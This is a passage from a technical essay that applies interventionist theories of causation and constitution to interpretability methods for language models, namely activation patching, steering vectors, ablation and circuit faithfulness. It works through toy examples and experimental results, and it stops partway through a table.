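Read literally, the exemption is too generous. P supervenes on s, but it also supervenes on the whole activation vector, since P cannot change unless something in the vector does. If the exemption covers the whole vector, a patch that changes both s and an unrelated number, such as one that encodes tense, still counts as an intervention on P, and the researcher would attribute the effect of the tense to P. The exemption should cover only the smallest part of the activation that determines P. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* proposes a related restriction, roughly that an intervention may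 change several levels at once but must be surgical within each level. This would allow a patch to change P and s together, but not s and the tense.

Even an acceptable intervention on P may have no single effect, for the same reason that raising total cholesterol has none. Starting from s = −1, a researcher can set P to 1 by raising s to 1 or to 3. Both changes turn "is" into "are", so P has a definite effect on the verb form. But the first raises the logit difference by 8 and the second by 16, so "the plural feature raises the logit difference by 8" is true only of raising s to 1. A concept can therefore have a well-defined effect on the answer without having one on the logit difference, the usual measure of the answer.

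### Can an experiment tell the two levels apart?

Critics reply that amended interventions establish less than they seem to. One hypothesis about the model is that P and s both cause the verb form. Another is that only s does, and P is a by-product of s with no effects of its own. A researcher could distinguish them only by setting P to 1 while s is −1, or P to 0 while s is 1. Neither is possible, so both hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment that anyone could run. Baumgartner and Gebharter make the corresponding point about wholes and their parts, where every change to the whole also changes a part.

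Woodward's theory has a deflationary answer to this, which he sums up as "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". If the two hypotheses agree about every possible manipulation, they describe the same causal structure, and there is no further causal fact for an experiment to miss. Woodward has also objected to calling the patch a common cause of P and s, because it should be possible to fix the effects of a common cause independently. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, respond that the label does not matter, because P and s are not identical and so the patch affects them by different routes.

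The network's code doesn't settle the matter either. It has an instruction that uses s and none that refers to P, but this doesn't show that s is the real cause, since the hardware has no component that refers to s. An interventionist can accept both s and P as causes, just as a car can leave the road both because it was going 50 mph and because it was going over 30 mph.

Experiments can still show whether P is a good summary of the activation. A researcher can insert activations from many plural prompts, with different values of s, and check whether the verb is always "are". If some plural activations give "is", the later layers depend on something finer-grained than P, and the claim about the plural feature needs correcting. This test does not bear on the metaphysics, but it addresses the part of the dispute that affects what a researcher should predict.

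### Parts and causes

Under the amended definitions, P counts as a cause of s, because a patch that sets P also changes s and the experimenter no longer has to hold s fixed. By the same test, s counts as a cause of P. This seems wrong, because having the plural feature consists in having s above 0, so s does not bring the feature about in the way that a spark brings about a fire.

Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this by requiring that X causes Y only if some intervention can change X before Y changes. P and s change at the same moment, so neither causes the other. The model produces the verb later, so P can still cause the verb form. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* reaches a similar result by requiring the variables in a causal model to stand for wholly distinct events.

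Constitution, or constitutive relevance, is the relation between a thing's behaviour and the activities of the parts that produce it. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for it, called mutual manipulability, based on how neuroscientists work. A component's activity is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of a whole if the component is part of the whole, some ideal intervention on the component changes the behaviour, and some ideal intervention on the behaviour changes the component. Krickel's example is a mouse searching for a platform hidden in cloudy liquid. Researchers can make the mouse navigate and see how its hippocampus responds, and can interfere with the hippocampus and see how the mouse navigates.

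Probing and patching together follow the same pattern. In probing, a researcher changes the task, for example by replacing "key" with "keys", and observes a component's activation. Patching reverses this, since the researcher changes the component's activation and observes the effect on the task, in this case on the verb.

Each half of Craver's mutual manipulability criterion rules out a mistake that the other misses. Blood flow in the brain increases during cognitive tasks, but people can still perform a task when researchers prevent the increase, so Craver does not count it as part of the mechanism. Probing can lead to the same kind of mistake, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Nobody can complete words without a beating heart, but completing words does not change the heartbeat. Ablation can likewise pick out a component that the network needs for everything,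 and whose activation is the same for "key" and "keys".

### Fat-handedness as evidence of constitution

Baumgartner and Gebharter object that Craver's test requires an impossible experiment. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch makes cells at the base of the leaves release potassium, their water pressure drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding supervenes on these events, so anything that makes the leaves fold must change at least one of them. If parts and wholes do not cause each other, the touch affects the folding and the cells by separate routes, so it is not an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the cells. The same is true of every other cause of the folding. So under Woodward's original definitions, Craver's test implies that the cells are not part of the mechanism, and that no mechanism has any parts.

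The amended definitions instead create a contradiction, because they make the parts and the whole causes of each other while the test assumes they are not. Adding the condition about time makes the theory consistent, but the experiments then give no evidence of constitution, because a touch that changes both the folding and the cells could entirely explain the correlation between them.

Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this fat-handedness as evidence. If the leaves and the cells merely shared causes, a researcher who kept looking would expect to find something that moved the leaves without affecting the cells. If every cause of the folding also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity constitutes the folding. They accept that this conclusion is inductive and could always turn out to be wrong.

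*Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (Romero, 2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain the relation between levels without supposing that wholes cause changes in their parts or vice versa. On Krickel's reconstruction, a component is constitutively relevant if it is a part of the phenomenon, every intervention on the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set of components, and every intervention on the component also changes the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Gebharter do not impose the last condition.

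Krickel thinks both versions fail. Romero's last condition is too strong, because a component can often change without altering the behaviour, as when s rises from 1 to 3 and the verb stays the same. Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion is too weak, because it applies to a set of components as a whole, and the set can include irrelevant parts. If someone stops a moving car with a huge hammer and breaks the windshield at the same time, the set can include the windshield along with the parts that move the car. Krickel adds that the criterion does not clearly separate components from background conditions such as the heartbeat, and doubts that scientists reason this way. The criterion also removes the distinction between experiments that start from the whole and experiments that start from a part, which was much of the appeal of Craver's test.

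Baumgartner and Casini defend a later theory, No De-Coupling, that excludes the windshield. It requires the set of parts to be minimal, meaning that removing any part would leave some cause of the behaviour that affects none of the remaining parts. Without the windshield, every cause of the car's motion still affects some part in the set, so the windshield does not belong in it.

Krickel proposes dividing the behaviour into stages. A component is constitutively relevant if an earlier stage of the behaviour causes a change in it and it causes a change in a later stage. For example, placing the mouse at a different point in the pool changes its hippocampal activity, and changing that activity changes when the mouse finds the platform. Since the component's activity and the two stages occur at different times, researchers can run ordinary causal experiments in both directions. A transformer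 fits this account well, because it reads the prompt, computes the activation and produces the verb in that order.

### Components as causal intermediaries

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take a similar step and replace Craver's test. They describe a behaviour as a process that starts with an input and ends with an output. An intervention on "the whole" is then an intervention on the input, so it no longer has to change a whole without changing its parts. On their account, constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, which means that the component lies on the causal route from input to output. They call this a kind of causal mediation, the idea that Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in GPT-2.

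Their evidence for betweenness consists of three experiments and a matching condition, each with a counterpart in interpretability:

| In the worm *C. elegans*, which backs away when touched on the head | In a network |
|---|---|
| Disable a neuron, touch the worm, see whether it still backs away | Ablate a component, run the plural prompt, see whether the verb changes |
| Stimulate the neuron, see whether the worm backs away | Insert the component's plural activation in the singular run, see whether the model writes "are" |
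| Touch the worm, record the neuron as it backs away | Run the plural prompt, record the component when the model writes "are" |
| Check that stimulation and touch produce the same kind of activity, in overlapping ranges | Check that the inserted activation resembles those on real plural prompts |

The last row prevents the error of attributing to a cause the effects of activity it never produces. Touching the worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but touch does not kill it because touch never produces such extreme activity. Ordinary patching satisfies the matching condition more easily than steering does because it takes the inserted value from a real run.

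Craver and colleagues say that passing these tests is sufficient for constitutive relevance but not necessary. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedals. Pedalling cannot move the bicycle without it, but pedalling does not change the bracket, so no experiment that changes the input will reveal the bracket's relevance. Patching likewise misses components that behave alike on both prompts.

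Baumgartner and Casini think this concedes too much. The revised test can show that something is a component but never that it isn't, whereas Craver originally wanted a test that distinguished components from everything else. It also turns constitution into a form of causation, so constitutive explanation is no longer a separate kind of explanation. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger had already argued that participants in the debate were too quick to accept that it was separate.

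They also find causal betweenness ambiguous. If it means only that a causal path from input to output passes through the component, then two of the three experiments already establish it, and the matching condition adds nothing. If it includes standing conditions such as the bracket, which do not respond to the input, then gravity and the weather seem to be components of cycling too. If it means that an actual influence travels from the input through the component to the output, passing all the tests is not enough to establish it.

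Baumgartner and Casini support that last point with a counterexample that translates easily into a network with three prompt templates. The input is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. Component d always copies the input, and the question is whether another component, c, is part of the mechanism.

| Template | Value of c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | 1 only if c and d are both 1 |
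| 2 | Always 0 | Same as c |
| 3 | Same as the input | Same as d |

A researcher who runs each experiment on a different template will conclude that c is a component, even though the subject does not affect the output through c on any template. On template 1 with a plural subject, switching c off changes the output from 1 to 0. On template 2, switching c on changes the output from 0 to 1. On template 3, a plural subject turns c on and the output is 1. The values of c match across the three experiments, but c does not depend on the subject on templates 1 and 2, and the output does not depend on c on template 3.

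Activation patching avoids this mistake if both prompts use the same template. On templates 1 and 2, c has the same value in the singular and plural runs, so patching it changes nothing. On template 3, the patch changes c, but the output still follows d. The result is correctly null on all three. Someone who trains a probe on one dataset and ablates on another can still make the mistake, even if both results are sound.

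### What "this circuit implements the behaviour" claims

Papers often report that a circuit "implements" a behaviour. This can be a causal claim, a claim about parts, or both, depending largely on what "the behaviour" means.

If the behaviour is the model's answer on a prompt, the claim is causal, because the circuit's attention heads are not part of that answer and finish computing before the model outputs "are". Patching supports this claim directly.

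If the behaviour is the whole run from prompt to answer, every head in the network is part of it, including those with no bearing on the verb. Researchers therefore need experimental evidence that a head is relevant. On Craver and colleagues' account, that evidence is causal, showing that the subject affects the head and the head affects the answer. On Baumgartner and Casini's account, causal evidence isn't enough, because constitution is a different relation from causation and requires a different test.

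Often "the behaviour" means a general pattern, such as the verb agreeing with the subject across many sentences. Baumgartner and Casini observe that touching a worm's head changes only the input to its escape behaviour, and that changing the behaviour itself would require something like rewiring its brain. Similarly, changing the subject of one sentence leaves the model's pattern of agreement intact. Ablating an attention head on every prompt can change the pattern, and patching the head on many prompt pairs can show how much of the pattern it mediates. Patching it on a single pair shows only that it mediated agreement in that case.

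"Implements" usually adds that the circuit carries out a particular algorithm, which is a claim of causal abstraction. The algorithm's variables supervene on the circuit's activations, so the circuit does not cause the algorithm to run. Patching experiments test whether the circuit and the algorithm correspond.

A careful report would separately claim that the components carry the effect of the subject to the verb on a stated set of prompts, that they account for a stated share of that effect, and that their activations correspond to a stated algorithm. The claim that the circuit contains all and only the relevant components is harder to support. Lieberum and colleagues' set of 45 components in Chinchilla is nearly sufficient for its task, but it could include irrelevant components. To rule that out, a researcher would have to remove each component in turn and show that the remaining 44 do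 worse.

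## Steering by adding to an activation

Most of the experiments so far overwrote an activation, or part of it, with a value from another run. Steering keeps the activation and adds a vector to it. Engineers use it to change how a model behaves on many prompts at once, for example to make it refuse requests or translate a word. They often build the vector as a difference of means:

1. Write two sets of prompts that contrast in the property of interest.
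2. Run the model on all of them and save the activation h at one site.
3. Average h over each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is v.
4. On a new prompt, replace h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a version called Activation Addition, in which researchers compute many candidate vectors, keep one, and add it at every token position of the chosen layer. Like any estimated direction, v also includes any other differences between the two sets of prompts.

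### Why adding a vector fails M1

On prompt x, the earlier layers compute an activation f(x). Patching replaces f(x) with a constant c, whereas steering replaces it with f(x) + αv. Because the steered activation still depends on the earlier layers, steering fails M1 in its strict form.

Eberhardt and Scheines place structural and parametric interventions at opposite ends of a continuum. A structural intervention, such as assigning patients to a drug or a placebo by coin flip, cuts a variable off from its causes. A parametric, or soft, intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes but leaves the dependence in place. For example, assigning people's incomes at random would be structural, while paying them an extra $10,000 a year is parametric because their income still depends on education and family background. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) formally describes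 a parametric intervention as taking a variable's original equation and returning a modified one. Steering fits this description because it replaces f(x) with f(x) + αv.

The two kinds of intervention support different inferences. Suppose social status S is 0 or 1, income equals S (in units of $10,000), and health = 2 × income + 3S. Before any intervention, a person with one more unit of income has 5 more units of health, although only 2 of them come from income. If an experimenter assigns incomes at random, income no longer depends on status, and the association between income and health falls to 2, the true effect of income. If the experimenter instead gives everyone a raise of one unit, income becomes S + 1 and health becomes 5S + 2. Richer people are still healthier by 5 per unit, so the raise has not removed the confounding. To find the effect of income, the experimenter has to compare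 people of the same status with and without the raise, whose health differs by 2.

Steering experiments make this comparison easy, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the vector. Social scientists often cannot clamp a variable, and in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables*, Eberhardt considers what they can still learn from a weaker intervention. Soft interventions also have an advantage over clamping, which hides a variable's causes. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment with independent soft interventions on many variables is enough to find the causal structure among them, whereas clamping can take several experiments. The single experiment requires more statistical tests and larger samples. This advantage matters little in a neural network, whose wiring is known. In practice, researchers add a vector because overwriting the whole activation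 would erase the information it held about the prompt.

In a single forward pass on one prompt, adding αv gives the same output as overwriting h with f(x) + αv. A single steered run therefore supports a causal claim about the raw activation just as well as a patch does. The failure of M1 matters when a researcher wants to generalise across prompts, because adding v gives h a different final value on each one, so its effect may differ too.

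### The same vector on two prompts

Let v have length 1, and let s be the activation's component along v. Suppose the later layers compute y = min(s, 6 − s), which rises until s = 3 and then falls. Prompt A has s = 0 and prompt B has s = 3.

| Strength α | Output on A | Output on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

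At strength 2, the vector raises the output by 2 on A and lowers it by 2 on B. The average output doesn't change until α exceeds 3, so a researcher who reports only averages would conclude that the vector does nothing at moderate strengths. If the researcher instead sets s to 2, the output changes by +2 on A and −1 on B because the prompts started with different outputs, but the claim "when s is 2, the output is 2" holds for both.

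One response is to let the vector depend on the prompt. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* groups activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres to build a separate vector for each input. The intervention is still soft, but the causal claim is now about a rule for choosing vectors, which is harder to interpret as a claim about one concept.

### Dose and reliability

In the toy model, the strength of steering has no simple relation to its effect, though in real models it sometimes does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues as showing that when a model represents a concept along a straight direction, the concept's log-probability rises linearly with steering strength.

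Even an effect that is linear in log-odds looks abrupt when measured in probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of the target answer start at −6 when α = 0 and rise by 2 for each unit of α. As α increases from 0 to 5, the probability of the answer goes from 0.2% to 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Testing only α = 0 and 1 would show almost no effect, and testing only α = 4 and 5 would show an effect that has nearly stopped growing.

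Some flat regions do not come from the choice of scale. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shape of Beliefs* that earlier work found plateaus in the logits themselves, where small additions had almost no effect, while large additions made the model produce degenerate text. Steering then works only with additions of intermediate size, and a vector's "effect" depends on which size the researcher chose.

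Earlier work had already questioned the reliability of steering. Wurgaft and colleagues list Tan and colleagues (2024) among several studies of its problems, which include less fluent text, less varied output and unstable effects on behaviour that steering was not meant to change. Duan's results for sparse-autoencoder features also suggest that steering is unreliable.

### Straight and curved paths

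Wurgaft and colleagues blame much of this on the assumption that a straight line is the right path from one concept to another. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

A circle shows why a straight line might fail. If the seven days are equally spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, in a region where no day lies. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the shorter route along the circle is 0.45 from each of them.

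Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then moved the activation from each answer to every other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it, with lower numbers meaning more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
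|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the curved path, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and, near the middle of the path, sometimes went to unrelated words.

Both routes in this experiment overwrite the activation at each step, so both satisfy M1. The straight route corresponds to ordinary steering because it visits the points h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), the starting average plus a growing multiple of a difference of means. The large difference between the two routes' results therefore comes from the path, not from a failure of M1.

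Sarfati and colleagues found a more specific side effect. They gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with roughly the right mean and spread. They then built a difference-of-means vector between lists with mean 300 and lists with mean 700, both with standard deviation 100. Adding half of this vector moved the mean of the model's predictions to about 500, as intended, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. So a straight vector can be fat-handed even when its two endpoints differ only in the target variable, because the model represents the values in between along a curve.

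The advantage of curved paths is less settled than these results suggest. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned the geometry from the model's outputs instead of fitting a curve through labelled averages. On the same four tasks, their method reliably reached the target answer. Its paths were more natural than the baselines' for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. They claim only that a useful approximation can be learned, not that a true smooth surface exists in the model.

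The Llama results are also limited in what they show about the network's internal variables. In all four tasks the concept is also the answer, and layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the activation there may resemble the output only because the model has nearly finished computing it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs directly, and they leave intermediate variables, such as the number of days to add, to future work.

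### Comparing a steering vector with the model's own activations

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether a successful steering vector puts the model in the state it would reach by itself. They began with a task where the answer can be checked, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves, and the task had two versions with different rules for updating that bit.

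At the token that records the bit, the researchers added a difference of means, restricted to 16 dimensions, to the activation. This was meant to flip the bit internally while leaving the printed token the same. If the later layers use this activation as the bit, the model should apply the next move to the flipped value. On new examples where the flip should change the next bit, the model changed it 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other, against about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also inserted an activation from another run in which the following bit was different, and the model mostly followed the move in the current run rather than the other run's continuation.

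This edit is additive and built from averages, like ordinary steering, but it behaves as a change to a variable. An edit can therefore fail M1 and still write a value that the network uses.

A standard steering method uses a function vector, a direction that researchers build from the outputs of a few influential attention heads. On the same task, this method produced the target bit on 64.3% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the change it made was 2.19 times as large as the direct edit's, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the bit. The function vector might still have worked through those dimensions at a later layer, or through another copy of the bit. Shih and colleagues do not rule out either possibility.

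They then tested ordinary language tasks: putting present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A correct prompt shows ten worked examples and then a query. The shuffled version pairs the same answers with the wrong questions, which hides the task. Every intervention is made at the final token of the shuffled prompt. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. They tested each model on 64 new prompts.

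| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same size as the full one | 0.665 | −0.028 |
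| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled to the natural size, they had almost no effect, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct prompt. In Llama the direction mattered, since vectors of equal length in other directions didn't help much. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for the correct task, so the vector's length seems to explain much of the effect there.

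The near-zero result for the one-layer patch is less surprising than it looks. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at blocks 7 and 8. Those heads run after blocks 7 and 8, so the correct prompt's activation there cannot contain their output. The comparison shows that steering adds something at the early site that the model does not produce there itself, but it doesn't test whether the vector resembles the model's state at the layers where the heads normally act. Shih and colleagues also chose one task, layer and strength per model because steering worked well there. They patched only the final token, but the task could be represented at other positions or spread over several.

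Two more tests narrow the possibilities. The first subtracted the same vector a few layers after adding it, which should leave the effect intact if the model had quickly turned the vector into a task state of its own. Early subtraction removed the effect, and much of it survived only when the researchers waited until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The second test swapped which of two arbitrary labels the prompt assigned to the right answer. The unsteered models mostly followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not reverse with it, so the vector was not acting as a general signal for "the correct answer".

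### Vectors chosen for their effect

Some researchers skip the averages and adjust v directly until the target answer becomes likely. Difference-of-means methods also involve a little searching, because researchers usually try several layers and strengths and keep what works.

This does not violate M3, because each comparison uses the same prompt with and without the vector, as with matched source prompts. M3 holds even on the training prompts, which both shape the vector and affect the output through the rest of the network. Similarly, choosing a compound because it lowered blood pressure most in a screen of a thousand does not confound a later trial of that compound.

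The search inflates the estimated effect of the vector it selects. Suppose a researcher tries 100 vectors that all have a true average effect of 0, and measures each with a standard error of 0.2 logits. The best of them will show an effect of about 0.5 by chance, but on new prompts its average effect will be about 0. This is ordinary overfitting, and testing the selected vector on held-out prompts corrects the estimate. Shih and colleagues chose their layers and strengths on calibration prompts and tested on others.

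Testing on held-out prompts cannot determine what an optimised vector represents. If the later layers use only the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) give identical outputs on every prompt, though the second vector also moves the activation five units in a direction that does not affect the output. A search that scores only outputs would score the two vectors equally. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which Shih and colleagues cite, concerns this problem. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) raises a related objection to scoring abstractions only by the output under intervention, which ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph.

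How much a steering vector's success counts as evidence also depends on how the researcher found it. Averaging over prompts chooses the direction without using the model's answers, so if adding the vector changes those answers, that is some evidence that the later layers read the direction. Success with an optimised vector is weaker evidence, as it was for DAS, because the search may have found a dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* proves that, under its assumptions, an intervention can correctly flip the output class by pushing the activation further along a steering direction than any ordinary input does.

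Fewer activations can satisfy a more demanding target. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would move the model's whole distribution over answers along its natural curve, for example from Thursday through Friday and Saturday to Sunday. The activations they found followed the curve fitted to ordinary activations fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for a straight line. Restricting the search to 32 dimensions derived from ordinary activations helped it find these activations.

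### Controlling the output and changing a variable

Shih and colleagues rank three ways to read a successful intervention, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Reading | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the answer directly | Apply it at the very end of the network |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Apply it before later layers and see whether behaviour changes |
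| The edit changes a variable the model computes with | Write a new value, vary the next operation, and see whether the result follows the variable's update rule |

The bit-flipping edit passed the third test because the researchers knew the rule for updating the bit and could therefore predict a different result for each next move. The function vectors for past tense and Spanish passed the second test. Nobody has written down an update rule for "the task is translation" or for most other properties that people steer, such as refusal, so the third test is not available for them.

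If a steering vector works on new prompts, that is good evidence that adding it controls the output, which may be all an engineer needs. But the vector need not correspond to any variable that the network itself computes and uses. In Qwen, there is little reason to think it does, because another task's vector worked just as well.

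## Activations the network never produces by itself

A site's natural range is the set of activations the network produces there on ordinary inputs, without intervention. Experiments often push activations outside this range. The function vector that made Qwen2.5-7B write past tenses was 77 times as long as the change a correct prompt makes at the same site, so adding it almost certainly gives an activation outside the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

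None of conditions M1 to M4 mentions the range of activations the network naturally produces, so a patch outside that range can still be an ideal intervention. Unnatural values matter for invariance, Woodward's term for whether a causal relation continues to hold under a stated range of interventions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it. Hanging such a heavy weight is still an intervention, but we learn little from it about how the spring behaves under ordinary loads.

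Suppose a neuron's activation h stays between 0 and 1 on ordinary prompts, and the later layers compute y = h + 10 × max(0, h − 2). Within that range, y rises by 1 for each unit of h. A researcher who raises h from 0 to 3 finds that y rises from 0 to 13 and can correctly report this as an effect of h. But the average increase of more than 4 per unit does not apply to ordinary prompts.

The mistake is worse if the claim is about a concept. Suppose the network represents the subject as plural whenever h is above 0.5. Setting h to 3 turns the plural feature on, but it also raises the term 10 × max(0, h − 2) to 10, when it is 0 on every ordinary plural prompt. Because that term is another cause of y, the patch is a fat-handed intervention on the plural feature, even though it is an ideal intervention on h.

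### Zero, mean, noise and resample ablation

Researchers who want to remove the information at a site have to put something in its place. Four choices are common:

- **Zero ablation** inserts a vector of zeros.
- **Mean ablation** inserts the site's average activation over a set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** inserts the activation from a run on another prompt, so it is the same operation as patching.
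- **Gaussian noise** adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the input tokens and uses the activations that result.

Suppose an attention head's output h is 6 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular, and the later layers compute y = h − 5. Singular and plural subjects are equally common. On a plural prompt, y = 1.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Does the head ever output this? | Resulting y |
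|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No | −5 |
| Mean | 5 | No | 0 |
| Resample from a singular prompt | 4 | Yes | −1 |

Zero ablation changes y by 6, but most of that change is unrelated to number, because zero ablation also removes the constant 5 that the later layers receive on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant.

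Mean ablation can also leave the natural range, as it does here. This is harmless in a linear calculation like this one, but it can matter a great deal when the natural activations lie on a curve. For example, the seven weekday activations in Llama form a loop, and their average falls inside it, where no weekday lies. Gaussian noise is unreliable for a different reason. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the model can still recover the correct answer when there is slightly less noise than in the original experiments. They prefer activations from a second prompt, partly because these tend to stay closer to what the model normally computes.

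Miller and colleagues studied how much these choices affect claims about circuits. The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness. A researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures, for example, what percentage of the full model's logit difference remains. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define such a test:

1. how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
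2. whether to ablate a whole component or a single connection between two components
3. which replacement value to use
4. which token positions to ablate
5. whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
6. whether to change the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues found that its faithfulness score depended on whether they ablated heads or connections, whether they used mean or resample ablation, and even how many prompts went into the mean. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's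 method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

On an interventionist account, a causal effect is always a difference between two values of X, so a circuit's faithfulness score should depend on the replacement value. If the corrupted prompts keep the sentence template and change only the names, the ablated components still supply ordinary grammar, and the circuit has to supply only the right name. If the researcher inserts zeros, the circuit has to supply the grammar too. Because no single comparison is the correct one, a circuit has no single "true" faithfulness score.

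Later work has tried to make the replacement value less arbitrary. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites optimal ablation, a 2024 method that chooses the value distorting the computation least. It also cites a 2026 result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and the inserted one.

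### Two natural activations can combine into an unnatural one

Resample ablation uses values from real runs, but a patch that replaces only part of an activation combines those values with the rest of the base run's activation, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the natural activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. If the source activation is c + (r, 0) and the base activation is c + (0, r), both are on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives c + (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r (about 1.41r) from the centre.

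These two points are an extreme case. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc and a researcher picks pairs at random, about 9.5% of the patched activations are outside it.

Grant and colleagues show that patching single coordinates can produce activations outside any convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points. If patching never left the shape, we could start at any point in it and replace each coordinate in turn with any value that coordinate takes somewhere in the shape. The shape would then contain every combination of these values, and the only convex shapes that do so are boxes. The same argument applies when the coordinates are rotated first, as in DAS, but the box's sides must then be parallel to the rotated axes.

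Real activations need not fill a convex shape, so Grant and colleagues also tested three methods. They added a difference of means to activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, passed activations from the same model through a sparse autoencoder without editing any features, and repeated a published DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. They then calculated the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than that between two sets of natural activations.

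### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call these departures from the natural distribution "divergence", and they don't regard all of it as a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v from the null space of W (the vectors for which Wv = 0) has no effect on the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. A patch can therefore move an activation far outside the natural distribution along the null space without changing any later computation.

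Divergence can also be harmless in a direction that later layers use. Suppose they use only the sign of a number b, and without patching, b is 3 when another number, a, is high and 1 when a is low. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output is the same.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They give an example in which adding a difference of means works for the wrong reason. A layer receives four numbers and feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 if its total is negative:

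- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show the class B activations with this difference added.

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
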